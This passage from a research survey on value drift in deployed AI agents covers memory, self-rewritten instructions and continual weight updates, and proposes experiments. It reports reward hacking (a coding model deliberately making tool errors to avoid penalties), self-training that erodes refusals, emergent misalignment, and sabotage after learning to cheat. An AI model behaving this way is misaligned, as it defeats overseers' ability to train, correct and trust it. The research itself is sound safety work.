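The problem persists in stronger models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the refund experiment, tested 11 newer models in the same four fields of sales, service, medicine and finance. Ten of them made unsafe choices in 90 or 100 per cent of the customer-service cases with memory, and in 0 to 10 per cent without it. In sales, the same ten models made unsafe choices in 40 to 80 per cent of cases even without memory, so memory can explain only part of their behaviour there.

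Liu and colleagues describe agents that fill their memories with their own successes, but the researchers designed all 40 cases. The results, like those from the hand-written histories in the original study, are therefore better evidence of how models use a misleading record than of how often work produces one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choice in any of the cases. With only 40 cases, its true rate of unsafe choices could still be as high as about 7 per cent, but the contrast with the other ten models is large. Fable 5 also barely changed in most of Liang and colleagues' experiments. A laboratory that tested only one of these models might wrongly conclude that memory is harmless.

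### Choosing the work, the feedback and the memory program

The most important choice is how often the work puts the target value under pressure. If every session rewards filing on time, the agent has little reason to think anything else matters, and the experiment comes close to training in a new value. If pressure comes up once in 50 sessions, it may occur only twice in a study of 110. Pressure in one session out of five would give the agent 22 chances to learn. In a few of those, a query should uncover a real error that the owner is glad to know about, because an agent that never sees caution help will learn what Han and colleagues' models learned from easy problems.

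Memory size can change what the agent writes as well as what it reads. When Liang and colleagues put about 2,300 characters of unrelated personal details in Sonnet 4.6's memory before the chores, its later rate of unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 per cent. The model wrote fewer notes that stated a standing rule, though the ones it did write were about as harmful as before. An agent with a nearly empty memory may therefore draw broader lessons than one that has worked for months, and a short study could overstate the effect of each session.

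| Choice | Failure it invites | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Only one kind of task | The agent learns a procedure for that job, which looks like a value because nothing else tests it | Mix in other work, and keep one kind of task for the tests alone |
| Numerical ratings, with an order to maximise them | The agent obeys the order | Let users react in ordinary words, and give no instruction about pleasing them |
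| Storing only successes | Selection produces a trend even if the agent draws no lessons | Add an arm that stores every episode |
| A reminder to take notes about the user | Notes record the user's wishes, so changed beliefs are hard to rule out | Ask for notes that will help with the work |
| Frequent rewriting of notes | Conditions disappear, and notes become broader | Keep every version, and run the rewriting program alone as a control |
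| A small memory | A few early notes dominate, or new ones push out all the old ones | Start with neutral notes from earlier work |
| A large memory | The agent rarely retrieves the relevant notes, or longer prompts change its answers | Log retrievals, and match the length in the neutral arm |

Researchers should also keep a complete record of each session, stored where the agent can't read it, so that they can follow every pressured session through the four stages. Suppose the bookkeeping agent stored notes from 15 of its 22 pressured sessions. By the end, 9 of those notes had lost their conditions, and the memory program retrieved 6 of the 9 during the month-end test. Restoring the missing conditions to those six notes and repeating the test would show how much of the change came from how the agent and its memory program had worded the notes. If the agent still filed without a query, it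 would be applying even accurate notes too widely, and better summaries would not solve the problem.

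## Letting agents reflect and rewrite their own instructions

An agent can treat a note about last March's accounts as background. Some agents can also edit the instructions that open every session, and a line there works more like an order. It also influences how the agent makes its next edit. Let $T_n$ be the text after $n$ rewrites, $W$ the model's weights and $E_n$ the agent's experience since the last rewrite. Then

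$$T_{n+1} = R(W, T_n, E_n)$$

where $R$ is the agent's rewriting, which varies by chance. The text may change because of the work, because the model prefers certain instructions whatever work it does, or because it copied the old version badly. Existing experiments only partly separate these causes.

### Overworked agents and the notes they left

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a February 2026 experiment by Imas, Hall and Nguyen, tested whether working conditions change the attitudes that agents express and pass on. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (in three independent runs), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The "Worker C" described earlier had to summarise a technical document, and the researchers varied four conditions.

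| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five or six rounds of revision with no explanation |
| Pay | Equal; unequal by performance; unequal by coin flip; or more for a system run by a human |
| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that weak workers might be shut down and replaced |

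This gives 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. Afterwards, the agents answered a survey about the legitimacy of the social system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe AI. They also wrote tweets and opinion articles.

Stated faith in the system fell by 2 to 5 per cent after repetitive work, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed the most. For Sonnet, scores after the two kinds of work differed by 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen overworked agent would express less faith than a randomly chosen lightly worked one about 66 per cent of the time. A shift this small in points can count as a medium-sized effect because the model's answers varied little from session to session.

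Sonnet also became more critical of inequality and more supportive of unions, redistribution, and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manner made no large difference for any of the three, which is a little surprising if the models were simply playing mistreated employees. However, the rejections went on for several rounds, so the agents were exposed to them much more than to the other conditions.

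In the 320-session follow-up, agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. One by Gemini included the instruction "remember the feeling of having no voice". Later agents that read notes by agents that had done repetitive work shifted too, although their own work was light. The researchers call this smaller experiment preliminary.

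### Separating a role from a lasting change

A reader commenting on the report argues that the result is role adoption, because the models recognised the familiar pattern of a frustrated worker under a bad manager and completed it. The prompts encouraged this by giving each agent a job title, colleagues and a boss, and by requesting a note on what it had noticed, learned or realised, which invites remarks about the experience.

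Imas, Hall and Nguyen largely accept the description but consider it less important than the critic does. An agent that handles insurance claims or shortlists job applicants could treat people differently because of the role it has adopted, and might even shirk or sabotage work it considers unfair. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment measured only what agents wrote. Some of that writing also showed that the agents suspected they were in a study, and a political survey straight after an odd job would strongly suggest one.

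The following arms would help to settle the matter:

| Extra arm | What it would test |
|---|---|
| An automatic checker makes the same unexplained rejections, with no team, manager or job title | Whether the shift needs a workplace story |
| Five or six revisions, each with a clear reason | Whether long, repetitive sessions are enough without arbitrary treatment |
| The agent reads another agent's rejected work, then takes the survey | Whether doing the work matters, or only having the story in the context |
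| A request for a note containing only what will help with the next job | Whether the original request produced the complaints |
| The same note, reworded in a neutral voice | Whether its facts or its tone shift the reader |
| Insurance claims in place of the survey | Whether decisions change as well as opinions |

The most informative test would combine the practical note, in which agents write only about how to do the work, with the insurance claims. If later agents that read these notes still reject more valid claims than agents with notes from light work, neither an invitation to complain nor a political survey could explain the difference. If the difference disappears when an automatic checker makes the rejections, role adoption becomes the better explanation.

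### Editing a constitution until it stops changing

Researchers can study reflection more directly by giving a model a constitution, a written statement of the values it should act on, and letting the model edit it. A fresh instance receives the edited version and may edit it again. The process ends when fresh instances consistently decline to change anything. Researchers can then compare how many edits different constitutions receive and whether different starting texts lead to the same final version.

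Instructions written as a list of short principles are easier to study than a long essay because researchers can track each principle separately. They can let the model edit the principles freely or have it rate fixed alternatives. Free editing can reveal changes that nobody expected, while ratings are easier to compare. Some models should give their ratings immediately and others should reflect first, to show whether reflection changes the ratings.

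An agent may revise its instructions differently in one long conversation than across a series of fresh instances. In a long conversation, the model sees its earlier edits and the reasons for them, so it may stop changing the text just to stay consistent with them. A fresh instance has no earlier edits to stay consistent with, but it may undo a sensible one because it can't see the reason for it. Researchers should run both versions, and a third in which fresh instances also receive the earlier reasons. Several instances could also discuss the text until none of them proposes another change.

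Contradictory principles can help test whether an agent really thinks about its instructions when it rewrites them. One version of the bookkeeping agent's constitution might require it to file on the due date without exception and also never to file accounts with an unexplained gap. Another version would say which duty comes first. An agent that thinks about the principles should change the contradictory version more often and make it consistent. If it edits both versions equally often, it may be editing only because someone asked it to.

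The model's training can also determine the outcome. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as crucial to how Anthropic trains its Claude models. An online guide with the same title reports that Anthropic showed the text to four Claude models and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the text. Asking repeatedly shows how much the answer varies by chance. But a model trained on a document will probably approve of it, and a single round of questions doesn't let small edits accumulate. A better test would have Claude revise both its own constitution and an unfamiliar one, and have a model without such training do the same. If Claude turns the unfamiliar text into something like its own constitution, the edits reflect its existing values rather than new ones.

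### What six models did with their own instructions

In the completed experiment closest to this design, Stroganov had models write their own instructions from nothing. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. There were 54 runs, three for each combination of six models and three framings. Most runs had a limit of 20 rewrites.

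For five of the models, Stroganov later checked whether the changes in runs framed as self-improvement had made any difference. He took questions each model had used in its own tests and generated new answers under the old and new instructions. The same model, under its old instructions, then picked the better answer without being told which instructions had produced each answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

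| Model | Runs it chose to end, of 9 | Average rewrites | Drafts rejected | New better / old better / no reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 43.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

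(The average for GPT-4o counts its longest run, which reached 101 versions, as 20.)

Whether a chain of rewrites settles therefore depends heavily on the model, and a laboratory that tested only Claude would conclude that self-editing ends almost at once. A settled text also doesn't prove that the model's values are stable. One Sonnet run ended with eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." With instructions this short, the weights determine nearly all of the agent's behavior, so the text's stability is little evidence of how the agent would settle a conflict at work.

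The models did no outside work between rewrites, so $E_n$ contained only their own tests. This makes the experiment a good baseline for a drift study. Researchers could run the same chain with agents that do real bookkeeping between rewrites and look for changes that did not appear in the baseline.

### Telling a reasoned revision from a copying error

GPT-4o's long run shows how much a text can change for no good reason. Stroganov measured the overlap between successive versions with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words in both versions divided by the number in either:

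$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In runs framed as self-improvement, about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each version were typically new. For two texts with equally large vocabularies, that gives an index of $0.7/1.3 \approx 0.54$. If every word had the same chance of replacement and none ever returned, only $0.7^{10} \approx 3$ per cent of the original words would remain after ten rewrites. Yet GPT-4o's text still contained the shared vocabulary of values after 100 rewrites, so the model must have kept those words more often than others or put them back.

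Two other findings suggest that the weights keep restoring the same values. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped at least one of four groups of value words that an earlier version had contained. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final texts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. Researchers could test this explanation directly by deleting a principle and seeing how often it returns.

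A model's explanation for an edit is poor evidence that the model had a reason to make it. GPT-4o described the fiftieth version of its instructions as a remarkable evolution, although it had kept the structure and mostly swapped adjectives. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward. Across 631 explanations, evaluations and statements about stopping, no model considered that a single test conversation might have misled it by chance.

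Asking a model to compare the results is better, but all 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts flipped when the order of the answers changed. The two answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may have favoured one position so strongly that it overlooked small differences. Using a separate judge, first tested on pairs with a known difference, could show which explanation is right. For a drift study, the test battery matters more than either judge, because a new instruction can leave ordinary answers equally good and still change what the agent does when disclosure conflicts with a deadline.

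To separate revision from copying errors, researchers can run a second chain in which the same model rewords the text the same number of times but is told to preserve its meaning. Any change in meaning in this second chain is a copying error. If reflection produces real revision, the reflection chain should change more than the second chain, and in a consistent direction.

Repeated chains help too. Suppose 20 independent chains start from the same ten principles, and each has changed one principle by the end. If each chain picked that principle at random, the chance that eight or more would change the same one is only about 0.4 per cent. Agreement on that scale would be strong evidence against random slips, but a long or awkward principle might be prone to errors in every chain, so the rewording chain is still necessary.

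If an agent revises its instructions for a reason, changing the evidence for that reason should also change the revision. Suppose the bookkeeping agent deletes its duty to query small gaps because ten queries found nothing. Researchers can restore the duty, then show one fresh copy of the agent the same ten cases and another copy ten cases in which the queries uncovered theft. The first copy should delete the duty again, and the second should keep it. Both copies need clean memories because *Layered Mutability* found that memory can preserve the effect of an edit after someone has restored the original text.

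### Two goals that come into conflict

Constitution editing shows how a model revises written text. To study goals that are in the weights, researchers could build a model organism with two goals that normally operate in different settings. For example, it might be trained to prioritize punctuality when it keeps accounts and disclosure when it plans deliveries. The training data could be documents that describe the model as having these goals, or example chats in which the model states them in its reasoning. The researchers would then give it the accounts of a delivery firm, where both goals apply, and let it reflect on what to do.

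One goal might take over, the model might settle each case separately, or it might adopt a broader rule that covers both goals, as value systematization predicts. Like other model organisms with trained-in values, this one cannot show that ordinary work creates new goals, but nobody tells the model how to resolve the conflict. Half of the models should learn the goals in the opposite order, because a model may favor whichever goal it learned last. Half should also have the settings swapped, in case models already associate accounting with punctuality. Some copies should face the same conflicts without reflecting, to show what reflection adds.

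Another design trains a model on its own conclusions. The agent makes a decision that involves two conflicting considerations, learns the outcome, and writes what it should do differently. It then invents more cases that demonstrate the new behaviour, and researchers fine-tune it on them. Repeating the cycle could turn a conclusion the agent reached once into a lasting habit. A variant first trains the model on a constitution, then on its own reasoning about possible changes to it, and tests whether the model proposes fewer changes each time.

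Experimenters should assign the outcomes at random. Of the bookkeeping agents that ask about a gap in the accounts, half could learn that they had uncovered a theft and half that they had wasted a day. If the agents' values later differ according to the outcome, experience caused the difference, because both groups had made the same decision. For the neutral-training control, another group should train on the same number of invented cases about page layout. As of late 2026, there appear to be no published results for either the two-goal design or the training cycle.

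### Reflection as an experimental factor

Of the studies covered here, only Ng and colleagues report results from varying how often agents reflect. Their 25 agents rated the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, and reflected once the total reached a threshold. With a threshold of 40, five agents revised their profiles, making their first revision after 18.6 steps on average. With a threshold of 80, two did, after an average of 27.0 steps, and with a threshold of 150, one did, after 35.0 steps. Each threshold had one run of 40 steps. A difference between five and one out of 25 could easily be due to chance even if the agents were independent, and they may not have been, because they shared a world. Many also died of thirst, and agents that die early never get to reflect, so the survivors' revisions are a biased sample.

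A fixed schedule avoids this problem. For the bookkeeping agent, researchers could vary what it reflects on after every tenth session:

| Kind of reflection | What the agent writes about |
|---|---|
| None | A summary of the month's transactions, of the same length |
| Strategy only | What would make the next accounts easier to prepare |
| Goals | Which considerations conflicted, and how to settle such conflicts in future |

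Agents told to discuss only strategy may still state a priority, such as that small gaps are not worth a query, so researchers should count how many of the reflections do this. They should also include agents whose revisions the program saves but never applies. These agents reflect and write revisions just as the others do, so comparing the two groups shows how much of any drift depends on the new instructions themselves.

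Praise for speed might have a stronger effect when agents reflect on their goals. Testing this requires comparing the effect of praise with and without such reflection, which takes twice as many agents per arm as a simple comparison to detect a difference of the same size. A smaller experiment starts from saved states. Researchers make three copies of an agent just before a scheduled reflection, give each copy a different one of the three kinds of reflection, and test them immediately afterwards. The copies have the same history, so differences between agents cancel out. With 40 saved agents, researchers could reliably detect an average effect of 2.5 points if each score has 4 points of noise and the effect is similar across agents. This design doesn't measure the effects of repeated reflection.

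The wording of the request can easily produce the result. In Stroganov's experiment, models chose to stop in 15 of 18 runs when they had no assigned goal, but in only 7 of 18 when the task was to create a better version of themselves. When the task was to become happier, 8 of the 18 final texts didn't mention the user. In one such run, GPT-4o had stopped mentioning that it was an AI by the tenth version, and it ended with lines that read like a wellness guide.

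Ng and colleagues showed each agent its original and current profiles side by side and asked it to decide whether it had changed. They acknowledge that this may suggest to the agent that change is expected, and they propose hiding the original profile in a later experiment. The comparison may also have influenced one of their main findings, that 27 of the 111 moral boundaries the agents added were about self-deception, such as promises not to present inaction as strategy.

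A neutral request to review the instructions should make keeping them as easy as changing them, and should not mention growth, improvement or moral development. Researchers can write several versions of the request and assign them at random, since a result that appears with only one wording probably comes from that wording. They could also add an arm in which agents may edit their instructions but are not asked to. Few may ever do so, but any edits would be much better evidence than requested ones that agents reflect during ordinary work.

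### When a change might be an improvement

Value drift need not make an agent worse. Suppose an owner tells an agent to file accounts on time but gives no instructions about unexplained gaps. After several months, the agent adds to its instructions that it should warn the owner before filing accounts that contain a gap. The owner may be delighted, but the change could still meet every condition for value drift. Researchers should therefore measure how far an agent's values have moved separately from whether they approve of the change.

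An agent's approval of its own revised instructions is weak evidence that they are better, because an agent whose values have changed will judge the change by its new values. Asking the released version is more informative. Stroganov's comparison did something similar by having the model judge under its old instructions, and GPT-5.1 then preferred the old version in eight cases and the new one in three. However, the released version may reject a good revision because it lacks the facts behind it, so researchers should give it those facts and ask again. A revision that both versions accept is more likely to be an improvement, though two versions of one model can share the same mistake.

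People still have to set the standard. Before the study begins, the developer should write down which changes it would welcome. The people affected by the agent's decisions should also have a say, since an owner might approve of an agent that conceals problems from a lender. Models can contribute without making the final decision. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models as co-authors of Anthropic's constitution. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* suggests that Anthropic should always consult its latest Claude Opus model about changes and say publicly when it overrides the model's view.

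Human approval of every edit may not prevent drift. An agent might change "query every gap" to "query gaps over £50", then raise the limit to £200, and later add an exception for urgent deadlines. Each edit looks minor compared with the previous version. A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to see either the latest edit alone or the full difference from the released instructions, then comparing how far each group lets the instructions drift.

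## Updating the model's weights during deployment

A reviewer can compare two versions of an agent's instructions line by line, but two versions of its weights differ by millions of numbers with no readable meaning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's skills and safety training are stored in the same weights, and nothing protects either from changes to the other. An experiment that updates weights therefore has to distinguish changes in the model's values from general damage to the model.

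### How an agent goes on training

A program collects the agent's transcripts and what happened next, such as a user's thanks or complaint. It selects some transcripts as training examples, or turns the reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights. Researchers save the new version, test disposable copies of it, and redeploy it to produce the transcripts for the next round. The program can adjust all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the network while its original weights stay fixed. Adapters take less compute and storage, so each agent in a study can have its own.

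Companies already update the weights of deployed models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Each round takes about five hours, and Cursor releases the new version only if tests show no significant regressions. A drift study should use only skill tests to decide whether to release a version, because rejecting versions that failed value tests would remove some of the drift the study was trying to measure.

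Researchers must also decide whether each round of training continues from the latest version or restarts from the released model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism and misalignment, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. When each new model started from the original and was trained to imitate its predecessor, the trait usually stayed level or faded. In experiments with free-form documents, it grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs.

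Traits often grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the latest version of the model and trained it to prefer its predecessor's replies to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this. Preference training of this kind always rewards differing from the original model, so the design itself causes some of the growth. Some models also became incoherent as the trait grew. One ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis, and a judge still scored it near the maximum for superstition, so a drift study needs a separate test of coherence.

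### What different kinds of training reinforce

Let $p$ be the probability that the bookkeeping agent reports a discrepancy when the deadline is close, and let $x$ be the log-odds of doing so. In supervised training, the agent learns to reproduce chosen examples. If it reports the discrepancy in a share $q$ of them, a small training step changes $x$ in proportion to

$$q - p$$

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn more reward. The average change in $x$ is then proportional to

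$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{report}} - r_{\text{file}})$$

where the two $r$ terms are the rewards for reporting the discrepancy and for filing on time without mentioning it.

An agent that imitates an unselected sample of its own work has $q = p$, so its behaviour does not drift in either direction on average. This fits Roe and colleagues' findings on imitation. Selecting the examples changes the result, just as selecting memories did. If users like on-time filings twice as often as reports of discrepancies, and the program keeps only transcripts that users liked, the odds of reporting halve with each round. An agent that starts by reporting 80 per cent of discrepancies and matches its examples exactly would report 67 per cent after one round, 50 per cent after two and 33 per cent after three.

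With reinforcement learning, an agent that rarely leaves out a discrepancy has few chances to learn that omissions are rewarded. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for an agent that reports 80 per cent of discrepancies and 0.01 for one that reports 99 per cent, so the same reward changes the second agent about sixteen times more slowly. Its score may stay flat for many rounds and then fall quickly. Both formulas treat one decision in isolation. In a real network, a weight update that changes this decision also changes others, and a drift study has to measure how far that effect spreads.

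Elcock and colleagues found clear shifts in 18 of 60 combinations of model and alignment measure after supervised training, but in only 3 after reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problem. Their reinforcement learning also penalised departures from the original model, which may explain part of the difference. Some supervised changes came early. One model's score for following instructions eventually dropped 11.8 points, with 7.4 of that drop occurring by the first checkpoint. Researchers should therefore also test partway through the first update.

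An agent can also invent its own practice tasks, suited to its current ability, and learn from its attempts. Researchers then don't choose what it practises, and it may find tasks with flawed scoring and learn to exploit the flaws (reward hacking). Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that creating practice tasks on a large scale led to unexpected reward hacking, even though the tasks came from real code and tests checked the answers.

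### Self-training and the loss of refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* examined models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, one model alternately writes coding tasks and solves them, while a program checks the answers. None of this practice material is openly harmful. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of requests for malicious code that the coding models refused.

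| Model | HarmBench, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | Malicious code, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion weights | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion weights | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion weights | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

The evidence that these four models became less safe is strong, because all four got worse on three test sets, including SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. HarmBench has only 400, so a 4.5-point fall on that test alone could be chance. There is only one trained version of each model, so the results provide less evidence about how much the effect would vary between training runs.

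The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero themselves on two of the smaller models for 200 steps, scoring them on HarmBench every ten steps. Both fitted curves declined gradually, whereas the refund experiment showed a sudden jump. This is the best published evidence that self-training can reduce safety little by little, though smoothing can make a few separate drops look like a steady decline.

SEAgent, a computer-use agent, stopped refusing some unsafe requests after training on a curriculum that became harder as it improved. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers on social media. Afterwards, it opened the editing program and started work. In 140 cases, the share of unsafe tasks it completed rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Greater skill could explain some of that rise, but a judge also found more unsafe intentions in most categories.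 The agent also stopped avoiding phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords.

Refusal is a narrow measure of a model's values. The malicious-code test gives the model a function to complete, and a model that has just been trained to write code may complete it because of that training, even if its values have not changed. The Base models had not yet been trained as assistants, so they had little safety training to lose. None of these tests measures which of two legitimate aims an agent favours when they conflict.

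The study also lacks a comparison that would isolate the cause of the failures. Das and colleagues criticise it for not showing that particular failures came from self-training rather than chance or another factor. Training a second group on human-written coding tasks for the same number of steps would show whether it matters that the model invented its own tasks.

### Harmless data and narrow lessons

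Kaplan cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues (2024) showing that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can weaken a model's refusals. Kaplan's own results suggest that the effect is uneven. After training on correct medical advice, a Qwen model refused 79 per cent of harmful requests instead of 87, a difference within the noise of a 35-question test. It was about as likely as before to turn down extra power or resources.

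A model can also pass every test before an update and fail after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) trained a Llama model to be fragile in this way, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. The model's safety scores dropped after a single step and were still much lower after hundreds. Nobody knows how common this fragility is in models that weren't trained to have it. In a drift study, a group of agents trained on neutral data would reveal the fragility, because those agents would change too.

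More recent work has found that narrow training can change behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and its later answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when it was presented in the training data as teaching material, so the apparent purpose of the examples evidently mattered as well as their content. The effect can be rare. In a later study of nine open models, insecure-code training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 to 0.68 per cent.

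A 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to on-the-job learning. Their model learned to cheat for rewards while training on coding tasks, then did badly on six tests of misalignment, including sabotage. An agent whose job rewards shortcuts could plausibly change similarly, but the people supervising it might notice and penalise the cheating.

In Kaplan's medical-advice experiment, the effect grew with the share of harmful answers among the 6,000 in each training set. Compared with training on entirely correct advice, the Qwen model's score for declining extra power and resources, with reasoning switched off, was 5 points lower when a quarter of the answers were harmful, 15 points lower when half were, and 43 points lower when all were. If work pressure had a similar effect, an agent under pressure in one session out of five might shift by only a few points.

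Kaplan also put 100 harmful exchanges into the prompt without any training. With reasoning on, this produced little or no shift, while training on the fully harmful set lowered the score by 12 points. This suggests updating the weights can produce a shift that examples in the prompt do not, though the training set was much larger, at 6,000 examples.

Replacing the model's reasoning with meaningless filler still appeared to hide some of the shift caused by training, roughly half as much as real reasoning did. Researchers should therefore run a set of value tests with reasoning both on and off after each weight update.

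### Training on what users say

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains personal agents on their users' replies. A judge model reads the user's next message and rates the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a hint, and training moves the agent towards the response it would have given with that hint. In the personal-agent experiments, the agent's weights changed after every 16 samples.

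The researchers simulated three users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look like AI output, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted a preference as learned once the agent's first reply satisfied it in three consecutive sessions, even though the user's opening message never mentioned it. Learning a preference took about 10 sessions on average when all three users shared one model, and 15 when each had a separate one.

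*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the student as arguably an existing case of an agent learning under bad incentives. The incentive is bad, but the experiment measured only style. It counted an answer as AI-like if it had bold text, numbered lists or boxed results, so the agent may have learned only to use plain formatting.

A small change would turn this into a test of values. One simulated student would ask for plain formatting to hide the use of AI, and another would ask for it because a screen reader handles plain text better. Both would reward the same answers. Researchers would then test whether the first student's agent had become more willing to conceal things in unrelated work, such as a fault in a delivery plan. If the agents shared a model, researchers could also test whether that student's influence reached the agent that helps the teacher.

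Composer's training shows how a reward hack can look like a change in values. The training process originally discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

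An evaluator who saw only the second habit might think Composer had become more careful. To test this, researchers could give it finished work containing one of its own mistakes. A more careful agent should admit the mistake, but one that has only learned to avoid penalties has no reason to.

### Distinguishing changed values from forgetting

Training can overwrite what an agent knew, including how to recognise a problem. The neutral arm described earlier controls for losses that any training might cause, because it is trained on an equal amount of work praised for its layout.

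Content-specific forgetting is still possible, because work done in a hurry may give the agent less practice at finding errors. Skill tests can help check for it. For example, if SEAgent can identify a phishing website when asked but visits it anyway during a task, it has not forgotten what one looks like. Broad knowledge tests, such as the one Elcock and colleagues used, can detect serious damage but may miss the loss of one relevant skill.

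Mixing old material into each update can test the same explanation. Researchers could devote a tenth of the examples to exercises in finding discrepancies, with no deadline and no choice about whether to report them. If reporting recovers, the agent had probably lost the skill or stopped using it. Old examples of an assistant behaving honestly would be a poor choice for this test because they would also retrain the value.

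It also helps to measure how far the model has moved from its released version. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

averaged over a fixed set of prompts, where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the released and current models give to the next word $y$. If a model that chose between two words 80–20 now chooses 60–40, $D$ is about 0.10.

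Because researchers save every version, they can compare agents from different arms at equal distances. Suppose $D$ is 0.05 on unrelated prompts for both a speed-trained and a layout-trained agent, but disclosure has fallen by 14 points in one and 2 in the other. The amount of change cannot explain that difference, so the content of the training probably does. Researchers could be more confident after comparing several pairs.

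They could also limit the distance directly by penalising it during training, as Elcock and colleagues did, or by choosing examples that change the weights less. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* left out the examples that would cause the largest adjustments, which preserved safety well in Qwen models and modestly in Llama 3.1. A drift study using such a filter would need a control arm that drops the same number of examples at random.

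A model may still differ internally from its original state after its score returns to the starting level. In some of the supervised runs by Elcock and colleagues, flattery got worse and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from where they began.

### Regular retraining on character

Character training builds traits, values and a manner of speaking into a model's weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a deployed agent a small amount of this training each day before it returns to work, in a cycle like Composer's. This would be a useful counter-condition because it tests whether a developer can keep an agent's values steady while its job puts pressure on them.

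No one appears to have published a test of this proposal. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the public literature had barely explored character training by mid-2026. *Open Character Training* (2025) found that trained-in personas withstand hostile prompts better than personas set by instructions, but it did not update the weights after that training.

The nearest result comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which gave one Absolute-Zero model a short course of safety training after its self-training had ended. The model's HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64.0 before self-training. That is 13 more safe answers out of 400, which could be chance, and a single course at the end is weak evidence about regular retraining.

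Character retraining may also have limited success. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that mixing safety data into training protects an agent only briefly if its environment keeps rewarding harmful behaviour. In the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Tests of character retraining should therefore rely more on giving the model tasks to do as an agent than on asking it questions.

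A good design would combine two kinds of praise with two kinds of retraining. After each update, half the agents would train on character data and half on the same amount of placebo data, such as advice about page layout. The character data should contain examples of honesty in other fields but never a choice between accounts and deadlines, or the agents would learn the answers to the test. The table shows two ways retraining might appear to work and how the disclosure score would change in each.

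| | Placebo data | Character data, if it protects | Character data, if it only offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised for layout | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Praised for speed | −12 | −4 | −4 |
| Effect of speed praise | −12 | −4 | −12 |

Agents praised for speed finish at −4 in both character columns. In the last column, though, the praise still has its full effect, and the retraining has only raised every agent's score. This offset might still be useful to a developer, but stronger or longer pressure would probably overcome it. Researchers need the agents praised for layout to tell the two results apart.

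### An example schedule

The agent can work through the 110 sessions of the bookkeeping study with memory turned off, so that only changes to its weights carry over from one session to the next. If users react to about 20 replies per session, ten sessions provide enough data for one update.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Part that changes | An adapter for each agent |
| Interval | Every 10 sessions |
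| Update size | 192 replies, in 12 steps of 16, each used once |
| Starting point | The agent's latest saved version |
| Saved each time | Adapter, training program's state, examples and random seed |
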